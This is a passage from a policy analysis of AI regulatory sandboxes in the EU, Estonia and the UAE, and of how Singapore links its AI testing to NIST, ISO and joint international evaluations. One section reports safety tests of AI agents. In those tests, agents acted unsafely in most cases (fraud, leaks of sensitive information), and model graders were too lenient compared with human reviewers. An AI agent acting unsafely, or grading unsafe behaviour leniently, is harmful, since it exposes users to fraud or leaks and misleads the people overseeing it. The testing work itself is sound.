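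Two governments could start by giving the same few applications to a tester from each country. If the testers find the same faults, the governments could agree to accept each other's test reports while still deciding for themselves what counts as a pass. Singapore asks accredited firms to commit to doing business in the country, and a partner would probably want its own testers exempted in return.

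## Running a sandbox that has legal powers

Only an authority with legal powers can make an illegal product legal. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, an app that renews prescriptions without a doctor's signature is unlawful, and a good report from an accredited tester cannot change that. The authority has three ways to help the company behind the app.

Suppose a start-up has built such an app for patients who take the same blood-pressure pills every month. With *compliance advice*, officials explain which rules apply, and a doctor still signs the prescriptions. In *supervised testing*, the start-up tries the app on real patients while officials watch, but a doctor still signs. Under an *exemption*, the app itself may renew prescriptions for a limited time, on conditions that replace the doctor's signature.

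| Step | Compliance advice | Supervised testing | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Usually the authority's existing powers | A law on supervised trials | A law that lets someone suspend named rules |
| Eligibility | The company has an unclear legal question | The product is nearly ready but not yet on sale | A specific rule blocks the product |
| Testing plan | A list of questions | Aims, methods, participants and end date | The same, plus the rules suspended and what replaces them |
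| Supervision | Meetings and documents | Regular results and reports of incidents | The same, plus the power to withdraw the exemption |
| Safeguards | Ordinary law | Ordinary law and a way to stop the trial | Substitutes for the protection removed |
| Exit | Written advice | A report on what the trial found | A decision on whether the product may continue |
| Change to the law | Clearer guidance | Evidence for a later revision | A decision to keep, amend or repeal the rule |

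The EU's AI sandboxes combine the first two designs. The UAE's RegLab uses the third, and Estonia is working on all three in two ministries.

### The legal basis

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox for supervised testing, alone or with other members. Companies join voluntarily. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), a participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for breaking the Act. Participants can use their sandbox documents to help show that they comply. Small companies join free, although the authority may charge them for exceptional costs. Another article of the Act lets participants process personal data for projects in the public interest if they need the data, keep it secure, do not share it and delete it afterwards.

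Article 57 does not waive liability for harm. If the prescription app renewed a dangerous dose during a trial, the start-up might escape a fine but would still have to compensate the patient under the usual liability rules. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that critics think this will deter developers from joining. But a waiver would only shift the losses from a failed trial to the patient. A government that wants more participants could instead require insurance and pay part of the premium for small companies.

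Countries differ in who can grant exemptions. Under the UAE's 2018 law, the federal cabinet holds this power, so a single decision can bind several ministries. Sigrid Rajalo, a senior official at Estonia's economy ministry, told ComplexDiscovery that Estonia plans to spread the power over three layers. A general regulation would define an experiment, sector rules would connect experiments to existing permits, and the company would sign an agreement with its sector's regulator. This would keep the decision with people who know the sector, but a cautious regulator could block a trial that the rest of the government wants.

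Estonia cannot set aside the AI Act, but it could still help many AI companies because the rule that blocks a product is often not about AI. The prescription app, for example, is blocked by the requirement for a doctor's signature. Bliq, a driverless-vehicle company from Berlin, needed permission to run cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, and Estonia granted it in May 2026. Bliq's chief executive said that, to his knowledge, no other company in Europe had an equivalent permit.

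### Eligibility and the testing plan

The European Commission's draft law on how sandboxes should work limited them to AI systems that are not yet on the market. This excludes a hospital that wants help with a chatbot it already uses, though Singapore's assurance sandbox takes applications of this sort. Authorities also have to decide how early to admit a product. EPRS cites researchers who want a separate track for early-stage systems, because a company with a rough prototype needs different help from one that is about to launch.

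Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre, asks applicants to its RegLab to have an innovative technology that is ready to test and would help the UAE's financial sector develop. It admits them in groups, according to the UAE Government. This lets officials compare applicants and reuse what they learn, but a company that misses a deadline has to wait for the next round, which can be costly for a start-up with a few months' cash.

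Applicants for an exemption should have to name the rule that stops them. Many will probably find that no rule forbids what they want to do, or that nobody is sure whether one does. Those applicants need advice, which is quicker than an exemption and does not expose anyone to extra risk.

The company and the authority then agree on a plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, requires this plan to be specific to the sandbox and include suitable safeguards. If the trial involves real-world conditions, the plan must also include the real-world testing plan, so the company negotiates only one document. The Commission's draft adds objectives, a timetable and methods.

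A plan for an exemption must be more exact. For the prescription app, it should name the provision on doctors' signatures, the medicines and patients covered, and the date on which the provision applies again. It should also state which results would lead to a permanent change in the law and which would end the experiment. Otherwise the company and the regulator can argue afterwards about what counts as success.

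### Supervision and safeguards

One AI product may fall under several authorities, and advice from one is of limited use if another objects later. The Digital Omnibus therefore requires data protection authorities to take part in a sandbox when a system uses personal data, and to supervise the data protection issues. Other authorities responsible for the system must also take part and supervise their own areas. Estonia's exemption plan would give companies a single point of entry, and the state would coordinate the ministries involved.

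A small state can run a sandbox without owning all the laboratories it needs. The EU and its members are spending more than €220 million over five years on test facilities for farming, health, manufacturing and cities. Sandbox authorities are supposed to direct small companies to these facilities where relevant. Estonia could leave part of the technical testing to a foreign facility and have its own staff concentrate on the legal questions.

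The company's patients or customers may not have chosen to take part in the sandbox. In ordinary supervised testing, existing law still protects them, and a doctor would catch many of the prescription app's mistakes before they reached a pharmacy. An exemption removes that check, so the regulator has to replace it. It could admit only patients with stable blood pressure and recent test results, tell them about the trial, give them an easy way to return to their doctor, and have a doctor review every renewal within a day.

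The regulator also needs a rule for stopping a trial. Suppose it would accept one serious error per 1,000 renewals and plans a trial of 2,000. If it stops the trial at the sixth serious error, it has less than a 2% chance of stopping an app that meets that standard and about a 93% chance of stopping one that makes serious errors five times as often. But the worse app would typically process about 1,200 renewals before its sixth error, putting six patients at risk. A safer plan would start with 200 renewals and a lower limit, then expand. Either plan depends on someone checking the renewals, since patients may not notice a wrong dose.

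### The exit report and the change to the law

At the end of an EU sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. The report does not certify the product. Article 57, as reproduced by Prighter, requires the bodies that later check the product to take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. This could save a company time, though "reasonable" leaves those bodies plenty of discretion.

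The authority may publish the report only if it and the company both agree. Companies have a reason to refuse when a trial goes badly, so the published reports may give too favourable a picture. National authorities also send the EU's AI Office annual reports on incidents and lessons, which could inform changes to the Act. A small state that hopes to influence other governments should make a public summary that includes failures a condition of entry.

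When an exemption expires, the old rule applies again and the prescription app becomes illegal, even if it made no mistakes. Someone therefore has to report on the trial and also decide whether to amend the rule for everyone, license the product, run a longer trial or stop. Amending the rule is usually fairest, because a special licence gives the first company an advantage over competitors that were not in the sandbox.

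Japan's experience shows that a sandbox can lead to changes in the rules. Its government certified 33 sandbox projects involving 152 organisations between June 2018 and March 2025. Takeshi Kito, who sits on the sandbox's committee, gave two examples of changes that followed, one to the rules on commercial drones and the other to those on property transactions, which had previously required paper. Two examples are not enough to establish a success rate, but those running an exemption scheme should be able to point to results like these.

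### The EU's timetable and Spain's head start

The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline for member states to open their AI sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level, with priority for smaller companies. It sets no date. The sandbox would cover the systems that the AI Office alone supervises. These are mainly AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and applications built on a general-purpose model that the same company, or another in its group, developed. Exceptions include AI in certain regulated products and in the courts.

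This division limits what small states can offer frontier developers. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so the AI Office would generally be responsible for a ChatGPT sandbox under the AI Act. A start-up that builds a legal chatbot on an OpenAI model would normally stay with its national authority. Estonia can therefore use its sandbox to learn a good deal about applications, but it has little to offer a frontier developer that wants legal certainty about its own chatbot.

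Only one of the 27 member states had a working AI sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. In April, EPRS had named Spain as the only one, citing a count from August 2025. In that count, five other countries were building a sandbox, four had announced one and 16 had not communicated any plans, which leaves one country unaccounted for. More sandboxes may have opened since.

Counts also depend on what qualifies as a sandbox. The Future of Life Institute called Denmark's sandbox operational in 2025, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025) that many member states had already set one up. The higher counts may include sandboxes that give advice on data protection but do not cover the whole AI Act. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a simulated sandbox as a pilot project. The simulation is useful preparation but gives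 companies no protection.

Spain began its pilot in 2022, two years before the AI Act became law. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, the category for which the Act sets strict requirements, such as documentation and human oversight. In December 2025 the Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines for other companies based on this experience. The guidelines may be more valuable than the help given to the 12 participants, because any company can read them.

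Twelve systems is a modest number for a country of about 49 million people. At the same rate per head, Estonia would have about a third of one system. A small state's sandbox will therefore need participants from abroad or from its own public sector. Otherwise its officials may not see enough cases to become good at the work.

### Estonia's testbed

Estonia's AI Testbed, which the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs announced in February 2026, is closest to the EU design. Public bodies, companies and research organisations send a short description of their system and the help they want. A first consultation establishes how risky the system is and which requirements apply. If the ministry accepts the project, it agrees on a testing plan suited to the risks.

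Besides legal advice and technical tests, participants can get reviews of data protection and fundamental rights, secure data environments and access to powerful computers. According to Werner, they may also receive a written report on compliance at the end. The lack of a guarantee is a small weakness, because a public agency that has spent months in the testbed should know from the start that it will get a written conclusion, even an unfavourable one.

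By early December there was no clear public evidence that the real-world trials planned for the second half of 2026 had begun. They may have started without an announcement, or the later EU deadline may have removed the urgency. Either way, outsiders cannot yet judge the testbed by its results. The ministry could fix this by publishing a short list of accepted projects, with each trial's start date and outcome.

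Applicants should also ask whether the testbed is Estonia's official sandbox under Article 57. The services Werner lists include cooperation with supervisory authorities, but not protection from fines. If the testbed has no formal status under the article, its advice could still be good, but a company could not assume that following it would prevent a fine.

The testbed can use the Institute of the Estonian Language's leaderboard, which compares language models on their Estonian, their knowledge of Estonian culture and their resistance to propaganda. The institute has found that simpler, cheaper models often do worse in Estonian. A city that plans to save money with a cheap model could check its Estonian on the leaderboard before starting a supervised trial.

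### Estonia's exemption plan

The economy ministry's plan would let companies run experiments that current law forbids, possibly including home delivery of non-prescription medicines. At Latitude59, the technology conference in Tallinn where ministers presented the plan in May 2026, the delivery company Wolt said it already offers this service in other Nordic and Baltic countries but not in Estonia.

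Accelerate Estonia, the government innovation lab that runs the framework, estimates that companies in Estonian sandboxes could raise almost €1.7 billion over ten years, about €220 million (about 15%) more than similar companies outside them. It also estimates that participants are 50% more likely than their peers to attract investment.

These figures come from the scheme's promoters and concern money rather than safety or better laws. The comparison is also difficult because ambitious companies with good lawyers are more likely to enter a sandbox and would probably have raised more money anyway. Studies of British financial sandboxes have the same problem. The lab's most persuasive figure is that five of Estonia's 20 best-funded start-ups needed some change in regulation to operate. This suggests that legal obstacles are real, though it does not show that the five needed a sandbox to overcome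 them.

The plan gained some European support on 4 December 2026, when EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes. They accepted that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are a recommendation that the Commission proposed in September. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes the recommendation as non-binding, but it still encourages schemes like Estonia's.

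### Estonia's code for AI agents

Estonia's third project is a legal experiment rather than a sandbox. When an AI agent books a flight or checks a bank balance, the website usually cannot detect whether a person or a machine is acting. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes", which would let agents act for people, companies and organisations within set limits. An agent's owner might let it view data but not change it, or limit how much it can spend. The government hoped to be the first in the world to give agents official digital identities.

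By October the plan was much smaller. Officials had first intended to let companies as well as individuals register agents, and to allow several per person. Under the new draft, only individuals could register agents, and only one each. A shared register would link the agent's code to its owner so that authorities could check whom it was acting for. The government would see how this worked before deciding on further steps.

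Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of criticism. The company called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. The only government body that did was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet.

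Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, raised the central objection, which is that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign transactions as reliably as an Estonian does with an ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, attackers could target the agents instead of the cards, and the whole system would become less secure.

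Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own. She also argued that agents need state regulation because users already give them credit card details and other sensitive access.

Her reply answers the worry that the state would treat software as a person, but it does not answer Ansper's. A code that links an agent to its owner does not prove that the owner authorised a particular payment, or that nobody has taken over the agent. The draft would let people register an agent, but if registration is voluntary, a website could not assume that a visitor without a code is human. Someone with separate agents for email and shopping could choose to register only one.

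The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November 2026. It would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). The stated aims are to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. The business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti (2026) reported that supporters called the plan bold and critics a PR stunt.

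The government was sensible to start small, given the criticism. A trial is useful only if it can fail, so before the first registrations the government should decide what it will measure, such as how many services recognise the code and how many registered agents are hijacked. It should also set a date for closing the register if the results are poor. Ministers will find it harder to close the register because the June announcement promised a world first.

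### The UAE's licences

Under RegLab, a company first applies for an exemption, and officials and businesses hold workshops to work out which rules its product affects. The cabinet then approves a temporary licence, and RegLab assesses the results and recommends new regulation. Because the cabinet can both grant the licence and propose a permanent law, a successful trial can lead directly to a change in the law.

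It is harder to find out how often this has happened. The UAE Government names licences in five areas: electric cargo aircraft, electric aircraft that take off vertically, self-driving vehicles, fractional bonds, and health data and disease registers. It gives no total for licences granted or laws changed, and does not link any of the five to a particular new law. The list may be incomplete. If it is complete, RegLab has licensed fewer than one area a year since it opened in 2019. Of the five areas, only self-driving vehicles depend mainly on AI.

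Aviation and vehicles are also special cases for anyone who wants to copy the scheme. A cargo aircraft has an identifiable operator, flies on approved routes and can be grounded if something goes wrong. A chatbot can reach thousands of people in a day, and its mistakes may go unnoticed. An authority with a good record of licensing aircraft would still need new ways to supervise a chatbot.

Companies in the UAE can choose from several other schemes. Abu Dhabi Global Market and the Dubai Financial Services Authority each run one for finance, the central bank has one for insurance, and the telecoms regulator opened another in 2023. The government describes the Abu Dhabi scheme as the second most active of its kind in the world but doesn't say how many participants it has. None of these schemes is specifically for AI, so it may be unclear where a company that sells health insurance through an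 AI agent should apply.

Sandbox Dubai is meant to solve this problem. The Dubai Future Foundation's *The Sandbox Perspective* (2026) describes it as a permanent scheme that coordinates regulators across the economy. Its first groups work on gig jobs, health and property technology. The foundation calls the approach a world first, but Japan put its sandbox under the prime minister's office in 2018 so that it could work across ministries. South Korea has run a cross-sector sandbox since 2019, and the foundation reports that more than 500 companies there have received temporary exemptions or tailored guidance.

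The foundation expects Sandbox Dubai to lead to clearer guidance, better supervision or new kinds of licence, but names no results so far. This is normal for a young scheme, and dividing the work by sector should help officials learn. But neither Sandbox Dubai nor RegLab yet provides the figures a foreign government would need before copying it. A simple public register would be enough if it listed each application, the rule suspended, the date of the decision and any law that changed.

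### What goes wrong

A shortage of applicants is the most likely problem for a small country. Even Japan certified only about five projects a year. Repeated extensions of the application deadline are an early sign of a shortage. If a sandbox has only one or two cases, officials may forget what they learned before the next company arrives, and they will be tempted to admit weak projects to keep the scheme going. The Digital Omnibus lets countries run a sandbox jointly, so Estonia could share one with Latvia and Lithuania. It could also reserve places for its own agencies.

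A shortage of lawyers and compliance staff may also keep small companies away. They get free entry to EU sandboxes, but critics cited in The Regulatory Review's article doubt that they have the staff to handle the application and the supervision. A short application form, like Estonia's, helps at the start. The authority should also ask companies that withdraw how many hours they spent.

Companies with a choice of sandboxes may pick the laxest. EPRS warns of this in the EU, where national authorities have different resources. A small state has an additional temptation to be lax. If a company tests a product in Estonia and then sells it across the EU, Estonia would get the investment, but other countries would bear most of the risk because about 99.7% of the potential customers live there. One warning sign is a group of participants with no other connection to the country, especially if a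 stricter authority has already rejected them. Officials from another member state could review a sample of testing plans, and applicants should have to disclose earlier rejections.

Some trials end without a decision. The regulator may want more evidence, two ministries may disagree, or the minister who supported the project may have left. Leo Ringer, an investor who spoke at Latitude59, warned start-ups about running out of cash within two months of final approval. The plan should set a date by which the authority must decide and publish its reasons. If the authority misses the date, the exemption should still lapse, because an automatic extension would reward delay and leave the public without the usual protection. The authority can reduce the harm to the company by starting its assessment well before the trial ends.

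Finally, officials can become champions of the companies they supervise. They work closely with the founders for months, and a successful company makes the sandbox look good. The language of some schemes encourages this. The Dubai Future Foundation wants regulators to be "co-architects" with the private sector, and an Estonian official at Latitude59 asked whether public servants should lose their jobs for not being innovative enough. Accelerate Estonia runs the exemption framework and also publishes estimates of its economic benefits.

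Officials cannot learn much about a product without close contact with the company, but a team that judges itself by investment raised will find it hard to stop a promising company's trial. One team should therefore help the company, and another, preferably in the sector's regulator, should decide whether the trial continues. The regulator could also choose and pay an outside tester to give the second team evidence that does not come from the company or its supporters. Outsiders should be suspicious if a sandbox never refuses an applicant, never ends a trial early and publishes only success stories.

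## Linking national tests to international standards

A sandbox licence is valid only in the country that issued it, but a test result can be useful abroad if people there accept the method behind it. Suppose a Singaporean company's hiring tool has passed a test at home and the company wants to sell it to an American bank. The bank's risk team uses the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and its auditors ask about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how an organisation manages AI. If nobody can relate the Singaporean report to either document, the bank will probably order new tests, so a country with a small market has to show the connection itself.

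A small state can match its requirements to documents already in use abroad, run joint tests with foreign institutes, or help write an international standard. Singapore has done all three. The UAE's lab starts from frameworks written by other bodies, and Estonia works within EU law, so most of the evidence comes from Singapore.

### How a crosswalk works

NIST's framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance organised into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. In October 2023, NIST and IMDA published a crosswalk between the framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. The AI Verify Foundation published a crosswalk between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024, and NIST and IMDA published one covering NIST's generative AI guidance in 2025.

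AI Verify's explainability principle is the easiest to trace through these documents because it now has only one process check. That check would require a lender, for example, to be able to identify the factors behind a loan refusal. The table combines entries from NIST (2023), the AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) and NIST (2025).

| Other framework | AI Verify item | Matching entry | Subject of that entry |
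|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | 2.1 | Map 2 | Categorising the AI system |
| NIST framework (2023) | 2.1 | Measure 2 | Evaluating the system for trustworthy characteristics |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2024) | 2.1 | A.6.1.2 | Objectives for responsible development |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2024) | 2.1 | A.6.1.3 | Processes for trustworthy design and development |
| NIST generative AI profile (2025) | 2.2.1 | MS-2.9-001, MS-4.2-003, MG-3.2-001 | Two actions under Measure and one under Manage |

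The match with Measure 2 is close. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* notes that NIST suggests explaining systems there with methods such as visualisations and feature importance. AI Verify's software already estimates how much each input affects a prediction, so the lender could put the same chart in its NIST file. The match with ISO/IEC 42001 is looser because an auditor would want to see the lender's objectives and its process for developing any AI system, and a chart about one model is at most an example of that process.

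Matched requirements are not necessarily equivalent. The Measure 2 entry lists items from all eleven AI Verify principles, so explainability covers only a small part of it. Conversely, the 2025 crosswalk matches one accountability item, 9.10.1, to 19 NIST actions. A company that ticks "yes" for that item may not have done all 19.

The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the 2023 crosswalk omits AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them to. These tests are the most distinctive part of Singapore's toolkit.

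Crosswalks also go out of date. The 2024 document matches ISO's controls on AI policy, resources and the use of AI systems only to a section of AI Verify called "Organisational Considerations". That section seems to have disappeared since, as all 106 checks in the current version fall under the eleven principles. A company using the current checklist would find no match for those three groups of controls. Every crosswalk should state which versions it compares, and someone should be responsible for updating it.

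### Compatibility is not adoption

An accurate crosswalk shows that two frameworks are compatible, so a company can reuse some of its work for one to meet the other. Such reuse was the stated purpose of the crosswalk between Singapore's framework and NIST's, which the AI Verify Foundation described in 2023 as a step towards lower costs for companies that face several sets of requirements. Compatibility does not, however, prove that NIST adopted anything from Singapore.

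NIST publishes many crosswalks. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* invites outside organisations to submit their own, which staff review against a few requirements, including a ban on advertising. NIST worked on Singapore's crosswalks jointly with IMDA, which is stronger evidence of cooperation than a listing alone. But a crosswalk does not show that a country has adopted the other framework. NIST had also matched its framework to an OECD recommendation and the draft EU AI Act, and the United States has not adopted the AI Act.

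The timing suggests that influence ran mainly from the United States to Singapore. NIST published its generative AI profile in 2024, and Singapore extended AI Verify to generative AI in May 2025, the month of the second crosswalk. Singapore had an earlier opportunity to influence NIST. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, NIST was still holding public working groups on its framework when Singapore released AI Verify in 2022, and the two agencies then began to work together. But the Forum does not identify anything in NIST's framework that came from Singapore. A revised American framework with a requirement taken from AI Verify would be much better evidence of Singapore's influence.

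Singapore has since completed a similar exercise with a Chinese state institute. It can link its framework to those of both rivals because a crosswalk does not require either rival to change its framework.

### The same test in three countries

Two testers can agree on every requirement and still get different results. The AI safety institutes of Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom found this out in November 2024, when they led the first joint test of a new international network. The test used Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone could download (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The institutes knew at least two of their three benchmarks were too easy for such a model, but they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about Llama.

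Each institute ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions whose answers are not in the text. The score for SQuAD is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For example, a system with 80% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of about 62%.

| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 F1 | Instructions for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Basic, with four examples |
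| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% | Basic, with no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first results differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. An agency with a 95% pass mark would have rejected the model on Singapore's first figure and accepted it on the corrected one.

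On SQuAD, the American team spent more time on its prompt and scored more than nine points higher than the British team. Both teams reported margins of error below half a point. Those margins account for chance but not for the choice of prompt, so a buyer who saw only one report would be far too confident in its score.

The American institute ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The network concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

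### Ten languages, then agents

The next round, which the network published in February 2025, followed that advice. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* (2025) lists ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and five subjects: violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The round aimed to find out whether safeguards that developers had built and tested mostly in English also worked in other languages. The best pass rates were about 99%, but these don't indicate how well the safeguards worked in the weakest language.

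The third round, from July 2025, covered AI agents and produced much lower scores. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands, one of them led by Singapore. That strand tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks, 1,200 software tools and nine languages. France and Kenya contributed new tasks, and several countries translated the material and had people check the results.

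Two models, which the network did not name, acted as agents. In English, they behaved safely in about 40% of cases overall. The highest rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. The tasks and models differed from those in the February round, so the fall from 99% is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

Two further models graded the agents' behaviour, and their grades differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the models were too lenient. If such a grader passed 60 of 100 runs and a person would have failed 23 of those, only 37 runs would be acceptable, and the automatic grade would overstate the pass rate by more than half. The network concluded that these graders could not yet replace people. It also recommended that testers record an agent's reasoning, which can reveal an unsafe plan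 even when the final result is harmless.

The United Kingdom led the other strand, on hacking skills. Testers gave two openly available models ten attempts at each task and varied one setting at a time. More randomness in the output reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text a model could process produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Another approach could still have solved these tasks, but faults in the testbed may have caused some of the failures.

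The three joint testing rounds are the clearest case of shared work. Singapore co-led all of them, and in the first round the institutes used both Singapore's Moonshot software and Britain's Inspect. But co-leading a test does not show that another institute changed its regular practice afterwards. The American institute, which helped lead the first round, is also not on the published participant lists for the next two.

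### From joint tests to joint guidance

The network changed its name at the end of 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Its role is to develop common methods for measuring what advanced AI can do, and it does not license or approve models.

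*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), NAAIMES's first guidance on best practice, is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks. Some of its advice would have prevented the confusion of 2024. For example, testers should always score different models' answers in the same way, but may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to find out the most it can do. They should document and explain every such change.

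The main influence on this guidance was American. NAAIMES names NIST's AI 800-2 as the most notable of the existing guides it builds on, and takes three test-design principles from it. NIST (2026) had already claimed in February that the network's early consensus reflected much of the work of CAISI, its centre for AI standards, and had promised to keep advocating for US interests. NIST has a reason to exaggerate its role, but the network's own document supports its claim of influence.

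Singapore's contribution to the NAAIMES guidance is smaller but visible. NAAIMES refers readers to IMDA's Starter Kit for advice on fitting a test to business needs, such as whether a hiring tool should avoid missing good candidates or screen out weak ones. It also recommends Moonshot, along with Inspect, as a source of ready-made benchmarks. The guidance excludes much of Singapore's expertise because it covers models rather than whole applications and leaves out red teaming and most questions about agents.

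Singapore's institute wrote a companion article on testing whole AI systems, and the network plans to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the network's next guidance adopts Singapore's methods for testing applications, that will be much stronger evidence of Singapore's influence than a citation.

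### Singapore's ISO project

An international standard reaches more countries than guidance from ten institutes, and purchasers can write it into contracts. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42, in which national standards bodies propose projects, comment on drafts and vote. SC 42's 42119 series covers AI testing.

| Part | Subject | Latest published stage |
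|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Final text awaiting approval, February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | Registered as a project, April 2025 |
| 8 | Generative AI that answers written prompts in text | Registered as a project; working draft in June 2026 |

iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2* (2025) gives the publication date of Part 2. The stages of Parts 3 and 7 come from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2* and *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, and that of Part 8 from ISO.

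Singapore says it proposed Part 8. In April 2026, on the first day of an SC 42 meeting in Singapore, Enterprise Singapore announced it as the first international standard for testing generative AI. The project was already well under way. A vote on the proposal had closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* dates the start of work to that September. Tao (2026), in *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust*, reported that the proposal had yet to be confirmed, but it is the text that the committee has yet to settle.

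ISO lists Part 8 as a technical specification rather than a full international standard. It uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and they require less agreement than full standards do.

It is unclear how much of the text Singapore wrote. Neither the version of the proposal in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* nor ISO's public listing names an author or editor. Some of the contents point to Singapore, such as the references to the joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025 and the use of Moonshot and Inspect as examples of open-source tools. But the proposal also cites a Japanese guide to red teaming, and any member of the network could have written the passages that point to Singapore. The convenor of the responsible working group is Adam Smith of the AIQI Consortium, not a Singaporean official.

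Enterprise Singapore says Part 8 builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit. IMDA published the final kit seven months after the vote closed, so that version could have influenced only the later drafting. Once Part 8 is out, an outsider could check it for signs of the kit's influence, such as advice to set thresholds before testing and to test an application's components separately, although other countries' testers might have suggested these too.

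Part 8 may also fail to make test results interchangeable. According to the proposal, it will describe what a good assessment should cover but will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could then follow it faithfully with 50 prompts and another with 5,000. Countries will find such a flexible document easier to agree on, but a foreign regulator would still have to read how each laboratory ran its test.

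Singapore has also contributed examples to ISO/IEC TR 24030, an SC 42 technical report on uses of AI. Its role with ISO/IEC 42001 is to adopt the standard. Enterprise Singapore leads this work and a programme to accredit the organisations that certify companies against the standard.

Hosting the April meeting also gave Singapore access to influential people. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a side event where an IMDA official chaired a discussion among NIST, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That same week, Singapore and its partner ANSI, an American standards body, trained South-East Asian officials in AI standards. The training may have more influence than the panel because those officials can take part in later votes.

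On present evidence, Part 8 is a joint drafting effort that Singapore appears to have started. It is Singapore's best chance of influencing other countries through formal standards, because they could use the finished text without adopting AI Verify or even knowing that Singapore was involved.

### A Chinese benchmark with MLCommons

Singapore has also worked on benchmarks with MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. The AI Verify Foundation and the National University of Singapore worked with MLCommons on a Chinese-language version of its safety benchmark, AILuminate. The Foundation's *Testing Real World Gen AI Systems* reports that it presented the project to almost 100 people on 30 May 2025, but does not explain who wrote the prompts or give any model's score.

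MLCommons provided the framework, and the local partners helped extend it to Chinese. This is a sensible division of labour for a small state, since developers are more likely to run a familiar test in another language than an entirely new one. However, this was joint work on another organisation's benchmark, and the next evidence to look for is a list of developers who report the Chinese results.

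### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a research agenda from the AI safety conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025, divides the field into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. Singapore's testing programmes belong mainly to the second area. The document draws on the International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts had published a few months earlier, so many of its ideas were already in circulation.

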